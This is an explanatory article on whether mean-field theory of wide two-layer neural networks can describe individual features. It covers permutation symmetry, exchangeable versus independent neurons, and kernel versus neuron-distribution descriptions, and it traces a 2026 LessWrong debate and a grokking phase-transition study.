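# Permutation symmetry and whether mean-field theory can capture individual features in neural networks

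## Neurons, features and the mean-field description

Artificial neural networks are mathematical functions that turn an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. They consist of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives using adjustable weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody picks the final weights by hand, so researchers have to examine a trained network to learn how it works.

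Mean-field theory and interpretability research both describe neural networks, but at very different scales. Mean-field theory comes from the physics of systems with huge numbers of interacting parts. It describes a wide layer by the statistical distribution of its neurons, much as a physicist describes a gas by its density rather than by listing its molecules. Interpretability researchers study a particular trained network to find the features it uses, such as "this text is in French", and sometimes the individual neurons that carry them. It is not obvious that a distribution over neurons can be used to locate a feature like this. Much of the disagreement stems from permutation symmetry, which means that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged.

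### A two-layer network and its neuron distribution

Most of the theory concerns a network with one hidden layer of N neurons. The literature calls it a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

Here x is the input, a list of d numbers. Neuron i has a list of incoming weights wᵢ, one for each number in x, and a single outgoing weight aᵢ. The product wᵢ·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The function φ is a fixed nonlinearity. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weight aᵢ sets how strongly, and with which sign, the neuron's response counts towards the output.

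The order of the terms in a sum makes no difference, so neither do the neurons' labels. Mukherjee (2025), in the lecture notes *STAT 946*, writes the identity out for an arbitrary reordering π:

(1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x) = (1/N) Σᵢ a_π(i) φ(w_π(i)·x)

A network with two hidden neurons can compute f(x) = ½[3φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)]. Exchanging the whole neurons gives ½[−φ(x₂) + 3φ(x₁)], which is the same function. Exchanging only their incoming weights gives ½[3φ(x₂) − φ(x₁)], which is a different function. To preserve the function, a reordering must therefore move each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings, all of which compute the same function.

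It follows that f depends only on which pairs (a, w) occur in the layer and how often. That information is the neuron distribution, written ρ. For a network with N neurons, ρ is a set of N spikes, one at each neuron's weights, each with mass 1/N, and the output is an average over it:

f(x) = ∫ a φ(w·x) ρ(da, dw)

The N spikes preserve every neuron's weights and lose only the labels. Taking N to infinity and replacing the spikes with a limiting distribution can lose more information, as can averaging the distribution over many training runs. Arguments about what "the neuron distribution" leaves out often conflate the spikes, the limit and the average over runs.

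### How the mean-field loop closes

Four groups worked out the mean-field description of two-layer networks in April and May 2018. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) derives an equation for how the neuron distribution changes during training. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) gives conditions under which training an infinitely wide layer reaches a global optimum if it converges. *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* (Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) treats neurons as interacting particles and estimates how far a finite layer deviates from the infinite-width limit. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2018) proves that the neuron distribution converges to a deterministic one as the width grows, even though the starting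 weights and the order of the training examples are random.

The idea rests on how one neuron influences another. Suppose training reduces the average squared error (y − f(x))², where y is the correct answer. Working out the derivative shows that neuron i moves in the direction that increases the average of

(y − f(x)) · aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

which is the match between the neuron's response and the error that remains. The other neurons appear in this expression only through the total f(x). Neuron 5 has no private channel to neuron 12.

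Mei and colleagues write the same quantity, with its sign reversed, as a landscape on which every neuron moves downhill. With θ = (a, w) for one neuron's parameters,

Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ′)

The term V is low where a neuron's response agrees with the target. The term U measures the overlap between two neurons' responses, so its average over ρ is high where many neurons in the layer already respond similarly. This second term can push neurons apart, and it matters a good deal for whether they specialize in different features.

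The mean-field argument then goes round a loop:

1. Fix a neuron distribution ρ. It determines the output f, and with it the landscape Ψ.
2. Let each neuron move on that landscape. A single neuron contributes only 1/N of the output, so in a wide layer its effect on its own landscape is negligible.
3. Collect the neurons in their new positions. Together they must form the same ρ that produced the landscape.

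During training, ρ and Ψ change together from moment to moment. At the end they have to agree, and physicists call this condition self-consistency. It is easiest to see when training includes some random noise and a penalty on large weights. Mei and colleagues show that the distribution then settles at

ρ*(θ) = (1/Z) exp{−β Ψ(θ; ρ*)}

where β is large when the noise is small, Ψ now includes the weight penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The unknown ρ* stands on both sides. Solving the theory means finding a distribution that reproduces itself.

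In *Mean field sequence*, an introduction for interpretability researchers, Dmitry and Lauren ran the loop as an experiment. They trained a wide two-layer network on a two-dimensional input and plotted its neurons, which formed a clover-leaf shape. They then held the trained network fixed as a background and trained 2,048 new neurons against it, each independently of the others. Together, the new neurons formed the same clover leaf and reached a very similar error. When the background was wrong, the new neurons did not line up with it. Step 2 held in this direct test, but the case was an easy one. The input had only two dimensions, and Dmitry and Lauren themselves call two-layer networks special because their neurons are so easy to characterise.

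Real layers have finite width, so it matters how many neurons the mean-field description needs to be accurate. Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons to tell apart two clouds of points with the same centre and different spreads, and the histogram of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors closely followed the predicted curve. Their general guarantee is much weaker than that fit, because the error bound grows exponentially with training time. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) removes the exponential growth for a class of problems that includes learning a target that varies along a single direction of the input. For these problems, a network whose width is polynomial in the input dimension stays close to the infinite-width limit until it has learned the target. The polynomial can have a high degree, and the proof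 needs several conditions that Glasgow and colleagues do not believe are all necessary.

### Why the formula divides by N

Using the factor 1/N, rather than the 1/√N of the older theory of wide networks, changes what individual neurons do.

With 1/√N in front of the sum, each neuron's gradient is of order 1/√N, so at a fixed learning rate (the size of the training steps) each neuron moves by about 1/√N. The factor in front of the sum scales the effect of that movement by another 1/√N, so each neuron changes the output by about 1/N, and all N neurons together change it by an amount of order 1. The network therefore learns while each neuron stays very close to where it began. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, the typical movement is on the order of a hundredth.

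When the output is scaled by 1/N, the gradient for each neuron is of order 1/N, so theorists raise the learning rate in proportion to N to compensate. Each neuron then moves by an amount of order 1 and changes the output by order 1/N, so the N neurons together again change the output by order 1. The output changes equally fast under 1/√N scaling, but individual neurons change substantially from their initial state only under 1/N, or mean-field, scaling. Under 1/√N scaling, the network behaves like a fixed kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that is determined by the random initial weights.

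St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, object that this contrast is too simple. They find that under 1/√N scaling, the movement of single neurons vanishes in wide networks, but the combined movement of the layer does not. If N neurons each move 1/√N, their total displacement is √(N × 1/N) = 1, so "no feature learning" overstates the case. But whether particular neurons come to carry particular features depends on the movement of single neurons, and here St-Arnaud and colleagues agree with the standard account.

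*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes a continuous scale of "richness" between lazy and rich behaviour. It shows that networks of finite width pass smoothly from one end to the other, and that a sharp break appears only in the infinite-width limit. Dmitry and Lauren conclude that it makes no sense to ask which regime a real network is in, and that one can only ask which of its mechanisms resemble which limit.

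### Features, privileged bases, superposition and circuits

Interpretability researchers have their own vocabulary, and four of its terms matter here.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses. The network may represent it with one neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction in activation space, where each axis is one neuron's response and each input is a point. In the two-layer formula, the simplest case is a neuron whose incoming weights wᵢ point along a direction that matters for the answer, so that wᵢ·x measures how much of the feature is present.

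A privileged basis is a set of axes, usually the neurons, that the architecture or training makes different from arbitrary directions. Because the nonlinearity φ acts on each neuron separately, relabelling the axes of the hidden layer leaves the function unchanged, while rotating them generally changes it. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

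Superposition means representing more features than there are neurons or dimensions, which causes interference between features. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Turning one feature fully on then produces a reading of −½ on each of the other two. This interference is tolerable if only one feature is usually present at a time.

A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons, usually across layers, that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, one neuron might respond to wheels and another to car windows, while a neuron in the next layer responds only when both are active. Describing a circuit therefore requires specifying the connections as well as the neurons in each layer.

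### Exchangeable neurons need not be independent

Mean-field theorists treat neurons as interchangeable. This is a much weaker claim than saying that all neurons have the same function, or that each neuron's function is independent of the others'.

The weaker claim is that neurons are exchangeable, meaning that relabeling them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exchangeability in Neural Network Architectures and its Application to Dynamic Pruning* that this holds after training whenever the starting weights are exchangeable and permuting the neurons does not change the network's function. Swapping two neurons and then taking a training step gives the same weights as taking the step and then swapping them, because the error does not depend on how the neurons are labeled. Each step therefore preserves exchangeability, so it holds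 after any number of steps.

The probability in this theorem is over random initialisations. A training run in which neuron 17 ends up responding to wheels and neuron 18 to windows is as likely as a run with the roles reversed. Both neurons are fully specialised in either run, so exchangeability does not limit how much the neurons of one trained network can differ.

The stronger claim is that neurons are independent draws from one distribution, so that learning what neuron 17 does gives no information about neuron 18. Suppose training always assigns three neurons one-to-one to three features (wheels, windows and doors), with all six assignments equally likely. These neurons are exchangeable, and they always cover all three features. If each neuron instead picks a feature independently, with probability one third each, only six of the 27 equally likely outcomes (22%) cover all three. Each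 neuron has a one-in-three chance of each feature in both cases, so the cases differ only in how the neurons are coordinated.

The two claims are easy to confuse because they are nearly equivalent for an infinite exchangeable sequence. De Finetti's theorem, from the 1930s, says that every such sequence is a mixture of independent ones, so one can produce it by first drawing a distribution at random and then drawing every item independently from it (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024, *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*).

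The theorem can fail for a finite set of neurons, as it does in the three-neuron example. If the neurons were independent draws from a distribution with probabilities p, q and r for the three features, any two of them would share a feature with probability p² + q² + r². This is always at least one third, and so is its average over any mixture of such distributions. The one-to-one assignment can't be such a mixture, because the probability that two of its neurons share a feature is zero. Gavalakis and colleagues give a smaller counterexample, due to Diaconis, of two binary variables that always differ.

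An approximate version still holds for finite sequences. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) proves that the joint distribution of k out of n exchangeable items is within k(k − 1)/n of a mixture of independent draws, using a distance that ranges from 0 to 2. If each item can take only c values, the bound 2ck/n also holds. The proof compares drawing balls from an urn with and without replacement. Once the neuron distribution of an exchangeable layer is known, assigning the labels is like drawing without replacement, and a few draws from a large urn have almost the same distribution either way.

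For a pair of neurons in a layer of N, the bound is 2/N, which is 0.0002 when N is 10,000. For the whole layer it is N − 1, far above the maximum possible distance of 2, so the bound is uninformative there. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos similarly show that any fixed number of neurons becomes independent as N grows, a property known in probability as propagation of chaos. This is compatible with strong coordination across the whole layer.

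A small calculation shows how much can hide in that gap. Let v be the variance of the yes-or-no variable "this neuron carries the wheels feature", and let c now stand for the covariance of that variable between two neurons. The share of the layer that carries wheels then has variance

v/N + (1 − 1/N) c

If the neurons are independent, c is zero and the share fluctuates from run to run. If c equals −v/(N − 1), the two terms cancel and the share is the same in every run. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, this requires a correlation of about −0.0001 between any two neurons, which is too small to notice by studying neurons in pairs.

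Some results suggest that training produces coordination of this sort. In *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2020) note that gradient descent correlates neurons that began independent. They prove that if the infinite-width network comes to fit its training data exactly, the finite network's deviation from it eventually vanishes at the 1/√N scale. A fresh independent sample of neurons from the same limit would normally keep an error of that size. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden had earlier reached a similar conclusion by less rigorous arguments, with the error falling from order 1/√N to order 1/N. In these settings, then, the trained neurons represent the target better than independent draws would. The proof by Chen and colleagues covers only the large-width limit and smooth nonlinearities, which excludes the ReLU, so it is only suggestive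 for practical networks.

The error from treating neurons as independent depends on the number of neurons per feature. With the same three features, increasing the number of independent neurons from three to 30 reduces the chance of missing at least one feature from 78% to about 3 × (2/3)³⁰, which is below 0.002%. With 1,000 equally likely features, 1,000 independent neurons would miss about 368, 3,000 would miss about 50, and 10,000 would usually miss none. Coordination can therefore be ignored in a layer with many neurons for each feature, but not in a layer with only one per feature. If a layer has more features than neurons, this count no longer applies, because assigning one feature to each neuron can't cover them all.

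### Four views

None of the mathematics above settles whether a statistical description of neurons can capture features. Four answers are on offer:

- Averaging over neurons erases features, because a theory that treats all neurons alike has no way to pick out the one that matters.
- The distribution over neurons already contains the features, as structure in its shape, which is the position Dmitry and Lauren take.
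- Mean-field theory works until neurons specialise, and from then on it needs a different form, with separate variables for separate groups of neurons.
- The neuron is the wrong unit to begin with, since networks may represent features along directions that many neurons share.

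## The view that averaging over neurons erases features

The sceptical view starts from a point mean-field theorists make themselves. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe infinite width as a limit in which theorists need only follow the neuron population as a whole, and "can ignore what each individual neuron is doing". Interpretability researchers often want to know what individual neurons are doing. If the theory works because individual neurons don't matter, it seems poorly suited to finding important ones.

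"Averaging over neurons" covers several different operations, though, and some of them discard much more than others.

### Neuron labels

The neuron distribution of a finite layer omits only the neurons' labels, which are arbitrary. If neuron 17 responds to wheels, anyone with the trained network can find it by comparing the network's neurons with the spikes in the distribution.

In *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a notebook page, the statistician Cosma Shalizi imagines a network in which unit 37 represents Nonna Anna's face. Reordering the layer might move the face to unit 212, but one unit would still represent it. He worries instead that there may be equivalent networks in which no single unit represents the face, so that finding it in one unit would be an accident of the initialisation. Mixing neurons might produce such a network, though reordering them can't.

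Averaging neurons' weights does destroy features. In the earlier two-neuron network, ½[3φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)], one neuron has outgoing weight 3 and incoming weights (1, 0), and the other has outgoing weight −1 and incoming weights (0, 1). Averaging their weights gives a neuron with outgoing weight 1 and incoming weights (½, ½), and a layer of such neurons computes φ(½x₁ + ½x₂). With a ReLU, the original network outputs 1.5 for the input (1, 0) and −0.5 for (0, 1), while the averaged network outputs 0.5 for both. Averaging one neuron's weights over many training runs also destroys features, because exchangeable neurons all have the same average. Mean-field theory avoids this by averaging the neurons' responses instead of their weights.

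### Neuron axes

Theories that keep only the kernel lose more than labels. Write h(x) for the list of a layer's N responses to an input x. The kernel is then

K(x, x′) = (1/N) h(x)·h(x′)

Theorists have good reason to work with the kernel. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) point out in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* that it determines the statistics of a wide network's output. The kernel is often all one needs to predict what the network computes on average.

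But the kernel stays the same when the whole space of neuron responses rotates. A rotation is a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity, so

Rh(x)·Rh(x′) = h(x)ᵀRᵀR h(x′)
= h(x)·h(x′)

Suppose two neurons respond (1, 0) to one input and (0, 1) to another. Rotating these responses by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The rotation leaves the kernel unchanged, at ½ for each input with itself and 0 between the two inputs. But each neuron, which responded to only one input before the rotation, now responds to both, the first with opposite signs and the second equally.

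Conversely, if two layers of the same width have the same kernel on a set of inputs, some rotation or reflection turns one layer's responses into the other's. The kernel therefore determines the responses except for their orientation relative to the neurons. Dmitry and Lauren write in a footnote that the kernel-like sum over neurons fixes the training dynamics "up to rotational symmetry", even at finite width.

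This would lose nothing if the axes were arbitrary, as they are in a linear network. Shalizi shows that if the hidden layer computes ux and the output is vux, one can replace u with ru and v with vr⁻¹, for any invertible matrix r, without changing the output. The hidden responses can therefore be mixed freely, and an individual unit means nothing by itself. Shalizi adds that nonlinearities complicate the argument, which matters a good deal here.

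The outgoing side of a nonlinear layer still permits rotations, because the next layer takes weighted sums and its weights can undo the mixing. But changing only the incoming weights can rotate the weighted sums only before the nonlinearity acts on them, and the order matters. For example, if the weighted sums are (0, 1), applying a ReLU and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (−0.71, 0.71). Rotating first and then applying the ReLU gives (0, 0.71), because the ReLU replaces the negative number with zero. Swapping the two neurons gives (1, 0) in either order, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

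With some nonlinearities, a few changes besides reordering also leave the network's function unchanged. One can reverse the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together, or double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights. Neither change mixes neurons, so the neuron axes are a real part of how the layer computes, even though rotating them leaves the kernel unchanged.

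Van Meegen and Sompolinsky make the same distinction for the networks they study, in which groups of neurons respond to particular sets of classes. Reordering the neurons preserves these groups, while a rotation in neuron space would hide them.

A network with a privileged basis need not put features on its axes, so the sceptic also needs evidence that trained networks do this. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) provides some. It tests whether different networks converge on similar neurons or only on similar spaces with arbitrarily rotated axes. A rotation-invariant measure of similarity can't distinguish these hypotheses, because its value is the same for any rotation. The study therefore used a measure that depends on individual neurons and tracked how the match between networks changed as it gradually rotated the basis. Across a range of architectures and training data, the axes matched better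 than chance. This doesn't show that each neuron has a clean interpretation, but it is hard to reconcile with arbitrary axes.

Keeping only a kernel loses no information when the weighted sums w·x follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero across the layer. The average products of these sums for pairs of inputs are then covariances, which determine the entire distribution. A wide layer with Gaussian initial weights begins in this state, and under 1/√N scaling each neuron stays close to its initial state during training.

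Under mean-field scaling, the distribution of neurons' weights can move away from a Gaussian. The clover leaf that Dmitry and Lauren plotted is one example. If its leaves are equal and evenly spaced, its weights have the same covariance as a round cloud, so the covariance alone is not enough to recover the leaves, where the neurons have specialised.

### How many neurons carry a feature

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky give the example of two networks that sort inputs into two classes. In one, each class activates only one neuron. In the other, each class activates half of the layer. The two networks' kernels are the same up to an overall factor.

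With 500 neurons and responses of strength 1, two inputs from the same class have a kernel value of 1/500 = 0.002 in the one-neuron network and 250/500 = 0.5 in the other. Inputs from different classes have a kernel value of 0 in both, so the kernels differ only by a factor of 250. If the single neurons instead respond with strength √250 (about 15.8), the kernels are identical.

Knowing the nonlinearity can rule out some rotations, since ReLU neurons never have negative responses, but it doesn't always reveal how many neurons carry a feature. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 15.8 multiplies its response to every input by 15.8. That neuron then contributes as much to the kernel as 250 unscaled copies, so nobody can tell from the kernel whether the feature is in one neuron or 250.

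This loss is serious for interpretability because a researcher would need different methods to locate a feature, or switch it off, in the two networks. Deleting the right neuron from the one-neuron network removes the response to a whole class, while deleting any neuron from the other network removes 0.4% of the response to one class.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky conclude that kernel methods average out important structure at the level of single neurons. They have a different objection to the equations for the distribution of weights, the approach that Mei and colleagues helped to found. They say these equations provide insight only in effectively low-dimensional settings.

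The second criticism is that the distribution over neurons is usually too hard to calculate. For a small greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, each neuron has 784 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. A grid with ten values for each weight would have 10⁷⁸⁵ cells, so nobody can solve for the distribution directly. Theorists make progress when the problem has a symmetry or a simple structure that leaves only a few quantities to track. In Mei and colleagues' example with two clouds of points, they only had to track the length of the weight vector. Glasgow and colleagues' guarantee likewise covers targets that vary along a single direction. One can always approximate the distribution by training a wide network and plotting its neurons, but the theory then adds little to what inspecting the network would show.

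So the weight distribution may contain a feature that nobody can extract from the equations. In that case averaging has not erased the feature, and better methods could extract it. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky themselves respond to this limitation with a new mean-field theory that tracks single-neuron responses.

### Single neurons in a very wide layer

The sceptic's further argument applies to the neuron distribution itself. Under mean-field scaling, a neuron whose response multiplied by its outgoing weight is typical in size contributes about 1/N of the output, or 0.2% when N is 500 and 0.01% when N is 10,000.

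Dmitry and Lauren rely on this fact when they say that removing one neuron hardly changes the loss. Suppose a 500-neuron network outputs exactly the right answer, 1. Removing a neuron that contributes 0.002 raises the squared error from zero to 0.000004.

Now suppose that this neuron is the only one in the layer that responds to some feature. With θ* for its weights and ρ for the distribution of the other neurons, the layer has the distribution

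(1 − 1/N) ρ + (1/N) δ(θ*)

where δ(θ*) is a spike at θ*. As N grows, this converges to ρ. A layer without the special neuron has the same limit, so the feature is simply absent from the limiting theory.

Treating the limit as an approximation to a finite network doesn't help much. With independent neurons, the finite-width error is of order 1/√N, or about 4.5% at N = 500, which is much larger than one neuron's contribution of 0.2%. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden derived a smaller error of order 1/N for trained neurons, but even that is as large as one neuron's contribution.

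Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether finite networks approximate infinite ones, as a computer's grid approximates a smooth fluid. If they do, extra width improves performance mainly by reducing the approximation error. A feature that depends on one ordinary neuron would then be part of that error, though an interpretability researcher might still care about it.

A reader of Dmitry and Lauren's introduction similarly asked whether their method could work for small networks that rely on superposition. Dmitry conceded that such networks are outside the usual mean-field setting and need a heavily modified theory. He also argued that mean-field predictions generally need far fewer neurons than one might expect. The distribution may be high-dimensional and have regions of very low probability, but accuracy on a random test input depends on an average, and averages converge quickly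 as neurons are added.

That argument is good for outputs but much weaker for features, because the average can be accurate even when the layer contains no neurons from a low-probability region. If a rare feature is in that region, the theory predicts the output well but gives little information about whether this particular network has the feature.

The 1/N argument fails for a feature carried by a fixed share of the layer. If 50 of 500 neurons respond to wheels, they make up 10% of the layer, and a group with that share still contributes to the average as the width goes to infinity. A small contribution can also matter when the other neurons' contributions nearly cancel. If the other 499 neurons add up to −0.001 and the sign of the output decides the class, a neuron contributing 0.002 changes the class.

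The argument also assumes that each neuron's response and outgoing weight are of ordinary size. In a layer of N = 500 neurons, a neuron whose response and outgoing weight are both √500 (about 22.4) contributes √500 × √500 / 500 = 1, as much as the entire output of an ordinary layer. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky find outlier neurons of roughly this kind in ReLU networks.

### The 2026 debate about deep learning theory

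LawrenceC raised similar doubts in April 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. In *Quick Paper Review*, he reviewed the paper by Simon and colleagues. He thought their programme, learning mechanics, was far less ambitious than interpretability and offered "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network".

Simon and colleagues accept part of this view. They expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and they compare it to physics and interpretability to biology. They also list a formal definition of "feature" among the open problems. Without one, theorists and interpretability researchers can easily misunderstand each other. When theorists say that a wide network "learns features", they all mean at least that its hidden responses to a given input change during training. A theorist can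 show this without identifying any feature an interpretability researcher would recognise.

On 25 April LawrenceC posted *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. It is mostly about a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks to memorise random labels, which undermined an older approach to explaining why networks generalise. In the comments, Dmitry Vaintrob, who wrote *Mean field sequence* with Lauren, discussed mean-field theory and compared the field to physics before the Standard Model, the modern theory of elementary particles. He said that early tools explain only a small part of what one observes, and that this doesn't show the approach is wrong. He also pointed out that mean-field theory reproduces the algorithm that networks learn for modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face), whereas fixed-kernel theory does not.

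LawrenceC wasn't persuaded by the analogy. He replied that physicists before the Second World War already knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy, while learning theorists have only very rudimentary accounts of how training produces capable systems. He wanted either a clear new insight or striking experimental results. Vaintrob answered that fixed-kernel theory always works with corrections to a trivial starting point, while mean-field theory provides non-trivial starting points.

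Within days, LawrenceC reported that conversations with Vaintrob and the papers that Simon and colleagues cite had made him slightly more positive about deep learning theory, at least about the mean-field work. Much of his pessimism had come from a sense that the field lacked a coherent research tradition with concrete successes. He now saw one in the mean-field work and the theory that grew out of it, which produced rules for carrying training settings over from small networks to large ones. His impression of infinite-width theory had come largely from the fixed-kernel kind, which he still thought did not describe how networks learn. He also still thought that a theory of which particular features a network learns was far from established.

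### Kernel losses and distribution losses

The table below compares pairs of networks that differ in one respect, and shows whether each description would differ too.

| Difference between the two networks | Neuron distribution at finite width | Its infinite-width limit | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the neurons | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotation of the responses | Different | Usually different | Same |
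| A class activates half the layer, or one neuron of matching strength | Different | Different | Same |
| One extra neuron of ordinary size | Different | Same | Differs by order 1/N |
| One extra neuron with response and outgoing weight of size √N | Different | Same | Different |

Kernel theories discard the axes and the number of neurons per feature, but mean-field theory usually keeps both. A layer of independent Gaussian responses is an exception, because rotating it gives another layer with the same distribution, so the distribution doesn't identify the axes.

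The neuron distribution loses only single neurons, and only in the limit of infinite width. In the example with two classes, the network that uses half the layer for each class keeps its 50–50 split at any width. In the network that uses one neuron for each class, the two active neurons make up 0.4% of a 500-neuron layer, and their share shrinks to zero as the layer widens, so the limit describes a layer with no active neurons.

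The last row is the most awkward case for mean-field theory because a single neuron contributes to the kernel at any width but disappears from the limiting distribution. Its response of size √N, squared and divided by N, adds 1 to the kernel. But the neuron has only 1/N of the mass in the neuron distribution, and its spike moves further away as N grows. If all the other neurons are silent, the network outputs 1 where the limiting distribution gives 0. A theory of such a network has to describe the outlier separately from the rest of the layer.

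## The view that the distribution over neurons contains the features

Defenders of the neuron distribution reply that important features are usually represented by many neurons, and that a group of similar neurons forms a peak in the distribution. In the earlier example of 50 wheel neurons in a layer of 500, a tenth of the distribution's mass is near the weights that detect wheels. Shuffling the neurons' labels does not move this peak, so dropping the labels loses no information about what the layer computes.

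Zohar Ringel's group at the Hebrew University has developed much of the theory behind this view, and Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan have argued for it among interpretability researchers. Vaintrob and Greenspan treat each neuron as a fairly simple object and look for complex structure in the population. They say people sometimes call this structure "features", though they think the field uses that word messily.

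### What the clover leaf shows about independence

The clover-leaf network is the simplest illustration, because the neurons in each leaf respond to similar combinations of the two inputs.

Dmitry and Lauren trained 2,048 new neurons against this network, each to predict the difference between the correct answer and the network's output. The leaves reappeared, so a neuron evidently needs only the background to find its place in the distribution. The wrong background, which resembled the Gaussian clouds of fixed-kernel theory, did not reproduce itself in this test, so not every background does.

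Dmitry and Lauren specify in a footnote that they assume neurons are approximately independent once the background is fixed. This is weaker than plain independence, because if the background differs from one training run to the next, neurons in the same network can be statistically dependent through the background they share.

The experiment also does not show how evenly the original neurons were spread out. Suppose the cloud has four equal leaves. If the neurons were independent, each leaf would contain about 512 of them, give or take 20, whereas neurons trained together might divide almost exactly evenly, and the two clouds would look the same on a plot.

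Dmitry and Lauren started from a network they had already trained, so they confirmed a distribution without predicting it. Predicting a distribution requires solving the mean-field loop.

### The theory of a single neuron

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) solve the loop for two tasks in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. Grokking is sudden, delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later starts to get new examples right.

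Rubin and colleagues study networks that train with random noise and a penalty on large weights until their statistics stop changing. The probability of finding a neuron with incoming weights w is then proportional to exp(−S(w)). Physicists call S the action. For a network with one output it is

S(w) = d|w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/2N) [Σ_μ t(x_μ) φ(w·x_μ)]²

The sum runs over the n training examples, and σ_w² and σ_a² set the typical sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights. The remaining error is t(x) = (y(x) − f(x))/σ², where σ² is the noise strength.

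The first term makes large weights improbable. The bracket measures how well the neuron's response matches the remaining error. The same match moves neurons in the equations of Mei and colleagues. The bracket is squared because the theory averages over the neuron's outgoing weight, which can take either sign, so a response strongly opposed to the error is as useful as one that agrees with it.

Other neurons affect w only through t. Two self-consistency equations determine t:

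f = Q(Q + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Q(x_μ, x_ν) = σ_a² ⟨φ(w·x_μ) φ(w·x_ν)⟩

The angle brackets denote an average over neurons drawn from exp(−S), and I is the identity matrix. A guess at the error t determines an action, which determines a distribution over neurons. The second equation gives the kernel Q for that distribution, and the first gives the outputs f for that kernel. These outputs imply an error, which must equal the original guess.

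The kernel is only an intermediate step here. The action gives the whole distribution of incoming weights, so the theory keeps the neuron axes that a kernel alone discards.

### From one cloud to separate peaks

In the first task, a "teacher" rule labels the data and the network is its "student". The teacher looks at a single direction w* of the input. With z = w*·x, the correct answer is

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z)

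and ε is −0.3 in the main experiment. There is one feature to find, and the overlap Φ = w·w* measures whether a neuron has found it. A neuron with Φ near 0 ignores the teacher's direction, and a neuron with Φ near 1 or −1 carries it.

When the input has many dimensions, the action along this direction depends on Φ alone:

S(Φ) = d { Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π) g (b − 2cg)² }, with g = Φ²/(1 + 2σ_w² + 2Φ²)

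Here b and c are the errors that remain in the linear and cubic parts of the answer. The number u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN) measures the influence of the data relative to that of the weight penalty. More data or less noise raises u, and a wider layer lowers it if nothing else changes.

Before the network has learned the cubic part, c is −0.3. With σ_w² = 0.5, the bracket (b − 2cg) rises from b for a neuron with Φ = 0 to b + 0.15 for a neuron with Φ = 1. The cubic error therefore further lowers S for a neuron that reduces the linear error by aligning with the teacher. If u is large enough, this effect creates new local minima in S near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1.

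The factor d in front of the braces makes the change abrupt. If d is 150 and one valley is deeper than another by 0.1 inside the braces, weights at the bottom of the deeper valley are e¹⁵ (about 3 million) times as probable as weights at the bottom of the other.

Rubin and colleagues distinguish three phases. In the first, S has a single minimum at Φ = 0 and the neurons form a single Gaussian cloud. Training has already stretched this cloud along useful directions, so the feature affects the cloud's shape even though no neuron is separate from the rest.

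The second phase begins at u ≈ 30.2, when the outer valleys become as deep as the central one. The distribution is now a mixture, and a randomly chosen neuron may sit in any of the three peaks. Rubin and colleagues compare the specialised neurons to droplets forming in a vapour. Each neuron that specialises reduces the remaining error, which weakens the pull on the rest. The valleys can therefore stay equally deep over a range of u while the share of specialised neurons grows.

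In the third phase, the central peak is negligible and all the neurons are specialised. A single distribution describes every neuron in all three phases, and in the last two the feature is a peak in that distribution.

### Testing the peaks on trained networks

Rubin and colleagues trained an ensemble of 200 networks with N = 700 neurons, d = 150 inputs and n = 3,000 examples, and repeated the experiment at other sizes. As they lowered the noise σ², the networks began to learn the cubic part of the answer near σ² = 0.18. The change was sharper in larger networks, as expected of a phase transition. The distribution of overlaps was also closer to the predicted curve in larger networks, including at rare values far from the centre.

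A Gaussian-process network, the fixed-kernel limit, would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, since the number it needs grows as d³. These networks learned it from 3,000, which is good evidence that the peaks matter for learning.

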